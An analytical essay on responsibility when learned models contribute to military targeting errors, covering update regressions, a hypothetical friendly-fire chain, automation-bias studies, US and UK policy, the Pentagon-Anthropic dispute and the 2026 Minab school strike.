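The British board that investigated the loss of the Tornado could call the Patriot computer's criteria too broad because somebody had written them down, and an engineer could narrow them. A learned model has no written criteria. Its developers give it many labelled examples, such as radar tracks marked "missile" or "friendly aircraft". A training program then adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the model's labels mostly match those in the examples. An investigator could read every weight and still not know how steeply an aircraft has to descend before the model labels it a missile.

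Investigators can test which inputs affected a learned model's label by running the model on the recorded track and changing the speed, the height or the missing IFF reply. In this respect a learned model is easier to investigate than a crew, because investigators cannot repeatedly put the same people through the same event under the same conditions. But the experiment covers only the cases investigators think to try, and it works only if someone has kept the exact version of the model and the exact data it received.

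Software without a learned model can also be hard to investigate. In 2003 Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce Patriot's false tracks, although people had written every rule in the program. Written rules have a clearer advantage in repairs, because an engineer who changes one threshold can usually say which tracks the change will affect. Developers usually repair a learned model by retraining it with more examples, which can alter its labels for tracks unrelated to the accident.

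An update can therefore make a model better on average and worse where it matters most. Suppose that a developer tests two versions on 10,000 recorded tracks, of which 20 are friendly aircraft coming in to land with a dead transponder:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 20 silent friendly aircraft | 5 | 15 |
| Errors on the other 9,980 tracks | 40 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.55% | 99.75% |

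Version 2 makes far fewer errors in total but three times as many on aircraft like the Tornado. A commander who saw only the bottom row would welcome it. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test about 3,000 tracks of these aircraft without a single error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate in this rare case is below one in 1,000. Few real recordings exist, so most of the tracks would have to come from a simulator, and the result would be only as reliable as the simulation.

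### One wrong label, five organizations

In a hypothetical case, an army buys this model for its missile batteries. A data company supplies recordings from exercises in which transponders nearly always worked, so almost every descending object without a transponder signal in the recordings is a missile. The developer trains the model on these recordings. An integrator, the firm that connects the model to the battery's radar and screens, displays only the most likely label. The air defence commander approves version 1, but the contract lets the developer install updates without asking again. Version 2 later labels a returning friendly jet a missile, and the operators, who have a minute to decide, fire at it.

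Each of the five parties has a defence. The data supplier's recordings were genuine and correctly labelled. The developer's model was more accurate than the contract required. The integrator built the display that the army had ordered, the commander never approved version 2, and the operators followed their rules of engagement.

The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that incomplete data can distort a system's results in unpredictable ways. Here the data were accurate but included too few examples of friendly aircraft with broken transponders. The developer could not have predicted this particular error, which is Matthias's point about learning machines. But errors of this kind were likely, and anyone could have found the shortage by counting the examples, so the developer's excuse is weak on Thompson's view of negligent ignorance.

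How a system displays the model's output matters as much as the data. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software filters out the alternatives before a commander sees them. If the model had rated the track 60 percent likely to be a missile and 35 percent likely to be a friendly aircraft, the integrator's design would have hidden the second figure, which might have made the operators hesitate. An inquiry that examined only why the operators trusted the label would miss that design choice.

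To work out what happened, investigators would need records from everyone involved:

| Organization | Records |
|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where and when it made the recordings; who labelled them and how; how many silent friendly aircraft they include |
| Developer | The weights of every version; training data and settings; test results for each type of track; known faults and whom it told |
| Integrator | The data the model received that night; the thresholds for each label; the display design; the installation log |
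| Commander | Which version was approved, for what use and on what evidence; rules of engagement; reports of earlier false labels |
| Operators | What was on the screen and when; their actions; their training with wrong labels; what they knew about the update |

Many of these records would belong to private companies, perhaps in different countries. A developer that replaces a model without keeping a copy of the old version destroys evidence without meaning to. The army has to require record-keeping in its contracts before anything goes wrong. Even then, secrecy could keep the records out of court, as it did in the Patriot case.

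In this example, the data supplier and the developer had the information and the commander had the authority, but nobody had a duty to compare how the two versions handled silent friendly aircraft. The army could close this gap by refusing to load any update until the developer had supplied the results of that comparison and the commander had accepted them. The developer and the commander would then both notice a missing result.

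*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that the duty under the law of war to verify a target applies at every stage, so people other than the operator must take some of the precautions.

### Do operators follow the machine?

Whether the operators share the blame depends partly on whether anyone could have expected them to doubt the label. Automation bias is relying too heavily on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is rejecting advice because a machine gave it.

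The most relevant experiment is an aircraft identification game that researchers first ran in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft was friendly. They then received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a middling background, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

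In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the game in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

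The cadets' training may explain this, but they also played three years later, when AI was much more familiar. The result comes from a game, where hesitating doesn't get anyone killed.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 such trials, and the analysis includes 516. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would apparently count as having rejected the AI.

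Better evidence of aversion comes from a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the study's abstract. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study and is written by one of its co-authors. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

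The researchers found no automation bias, but operators could approve fewer of the AI's targets and still approve the wrong ones. An explanation that makes them more willing to approve a strike is an improvement only if the AI's recommendation is right.

Other experiments give different answers:

- Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short films each and asked them to shoot only at people with hostile intent. Some films had AI labels on the objects in view. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. A sample of 81 could easily miss a small effect.
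- In two experiments from 2024, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* found that random advice from a robot reduced the accuracy of threat identification by about 20 percent. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than of an enemy, which is somewhat reassuring.
- Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work with a robot or a human assistant for three months and then choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. Advice changed the answers of 49 percent of those with a robot and 48 percent of those with a human. The study had no group without advice, so some of these cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

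These results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks were so different. The Australian cadets could see whether a man was holding a rifle or a camera, and they ignored the labels. In the 2024 robot experiments, participants were more likely to defer to the robot when their first answer was wrong, and they had been less confident in those answers. A Patriot crew sees only symbols on a screen, so it has much less information to check a label against. None of these studies tested trained air defence crews on a screen where thousands of tracks were friendly and almost none were missiles, though that experiment would be the most useful to an inquiry.

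### What the rules give the people they name

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a working group and a flowchart of the decisions officials must make before a weapon can proceed.

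The directive works fairly well for weapons that need this approval, because the reviewing officials have a duty, receive test results, and can refuse approval. It also requires new tests when the software changes, so version 2 in the invented case should not have reached the battery unexamined. However, it does not require senior review for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, which is much of what Patriot and Aegis do.

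A larger gap, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, is that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets to a person. The same model might therefore fall under the directive when it runs inside a missile battery, but not when it runs at a headquarters that sends its labels to the battery over a data link.

The directive may change soon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It argues that the new version should treat the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system, which would close the hole. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* asked only for tighter definitions. The deadline was 3 September,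 but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version.

Britain's policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. Its standard is "appropriate human oversight" rather than the American "human judgment", according to a comparison of allied policies on The Cove, an Australian Army website. UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major organization in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with its ethical principles. The law firm Burges Salmon says the obligations in the ministry's guidance continue throughout a system's life, which suits a model that changes after approval.

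These officers clearly have a duty, but their usefulness after a bad update depends on whether they can withdraw a model the same day or only report that it breaks the rules. If they can only report, they would be in much the same position as the British official for combat identification who had no budget and no line authority. An officer who oversees AI for a whole service is also unlikely to know which version is running in one battery unless the developer and the unit have to report it. Like a duty holder, the officer has no say over an ally's software.

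Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years without producing a binding treaty. Kahn and colleagues quote a draft from May 2025 that would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft gives this duty to governments but does not assign it to any particular person. It also focuses on the operator's psychology. In the invented case, even level-headed operators would have had nothing on the screen to make them doubt the label.

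### When the supplier can still change the model

An AI supplier often keeps some influence over its product after delivery, because it trains the updates, decides which requests the model will refuse, and may run the model on its own computers. In 2026 this led to a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal appeals court accepted this argument on 25 September by two votes to one.

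In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law because it considered the designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested the rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

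The government's concern about updates is reasonable. A commander has to know that a model that passed its tests in spring will work the same way in autumn, and no army would buy a missile whose manufacturer could alter its guidance in the middle of a battle. But the supplier also has a reasonable concern. It usually knows the most about how the model fails, but if it has no say over how the model is used, it cannot stop a customer from using it in a way nobody has tested, and people may blame its product afterwards.

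A contract could give the military control over the model, letting it run a fixed version and decide when to replace it, and require the supplier to report every fault it discovered. This would also simplify an inquiry, because the supplier would answer for what it knew and reported, and the military for what it installed. The duty to report would go further than the warning condition in *Boyle*, which only affects whether a supplier can be sued. The contract would not settle the argument over autonomous weapons and surveillance, which is about who may decide what the model is used for.

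### The school at Minab

The best-known fatal strike of 2026 with reported AI involvement was an attack on a school, not friendly fire. On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children.

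The United States has published no findings on AI's role in the Iran school strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that an investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved. The results were still unpublished in late October.

American commanders have been open about using AI to choose targets faster. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who wrote on 11 March that AI tools could turn hours or days of work into seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions. It also reports that the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software, let a team of 20 do work that took 2,000 people in 2003. None of this shows what the software did in the Minab strike.

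Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account, which relied on officials involved in the unreleased review. They said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's headline mentions only the last of these four causes. If the officials are right, AI was involved, but nobody outside the review can check how much difference it made.

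Other statements are opinion or inference. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. In March, long before Bloomberg's report, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Early accounts of AI in war deserve particular caution. Kahn and colleagues think the first reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to check each target. No official has said that AI played any part in the Kuwaiti shootdown of three American F-15Es in March, although a New Lines Magazine headline connected the two.

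The reported causes at Minab could easily have made each other worse. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human team identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 in a day. If one team had to check all 50 that day, its time for each target would fall from about two and a half working days to less than ten minutes. Cutting the staff would reduce it further. If the satellite images were out of date, even a model that read them perfectly could have recommended the wrong building. Part of the responsibility would then lie with whoever was supposed to keep the images current and with the commanders who set the pace.

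Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The extra checks will help only if they use newer or different information. A second model that analyzes the same outdated images is likely to confirm the first model's mistake, much as the Patriot batteries near Karbala reinforced each other's false reports in 2003.
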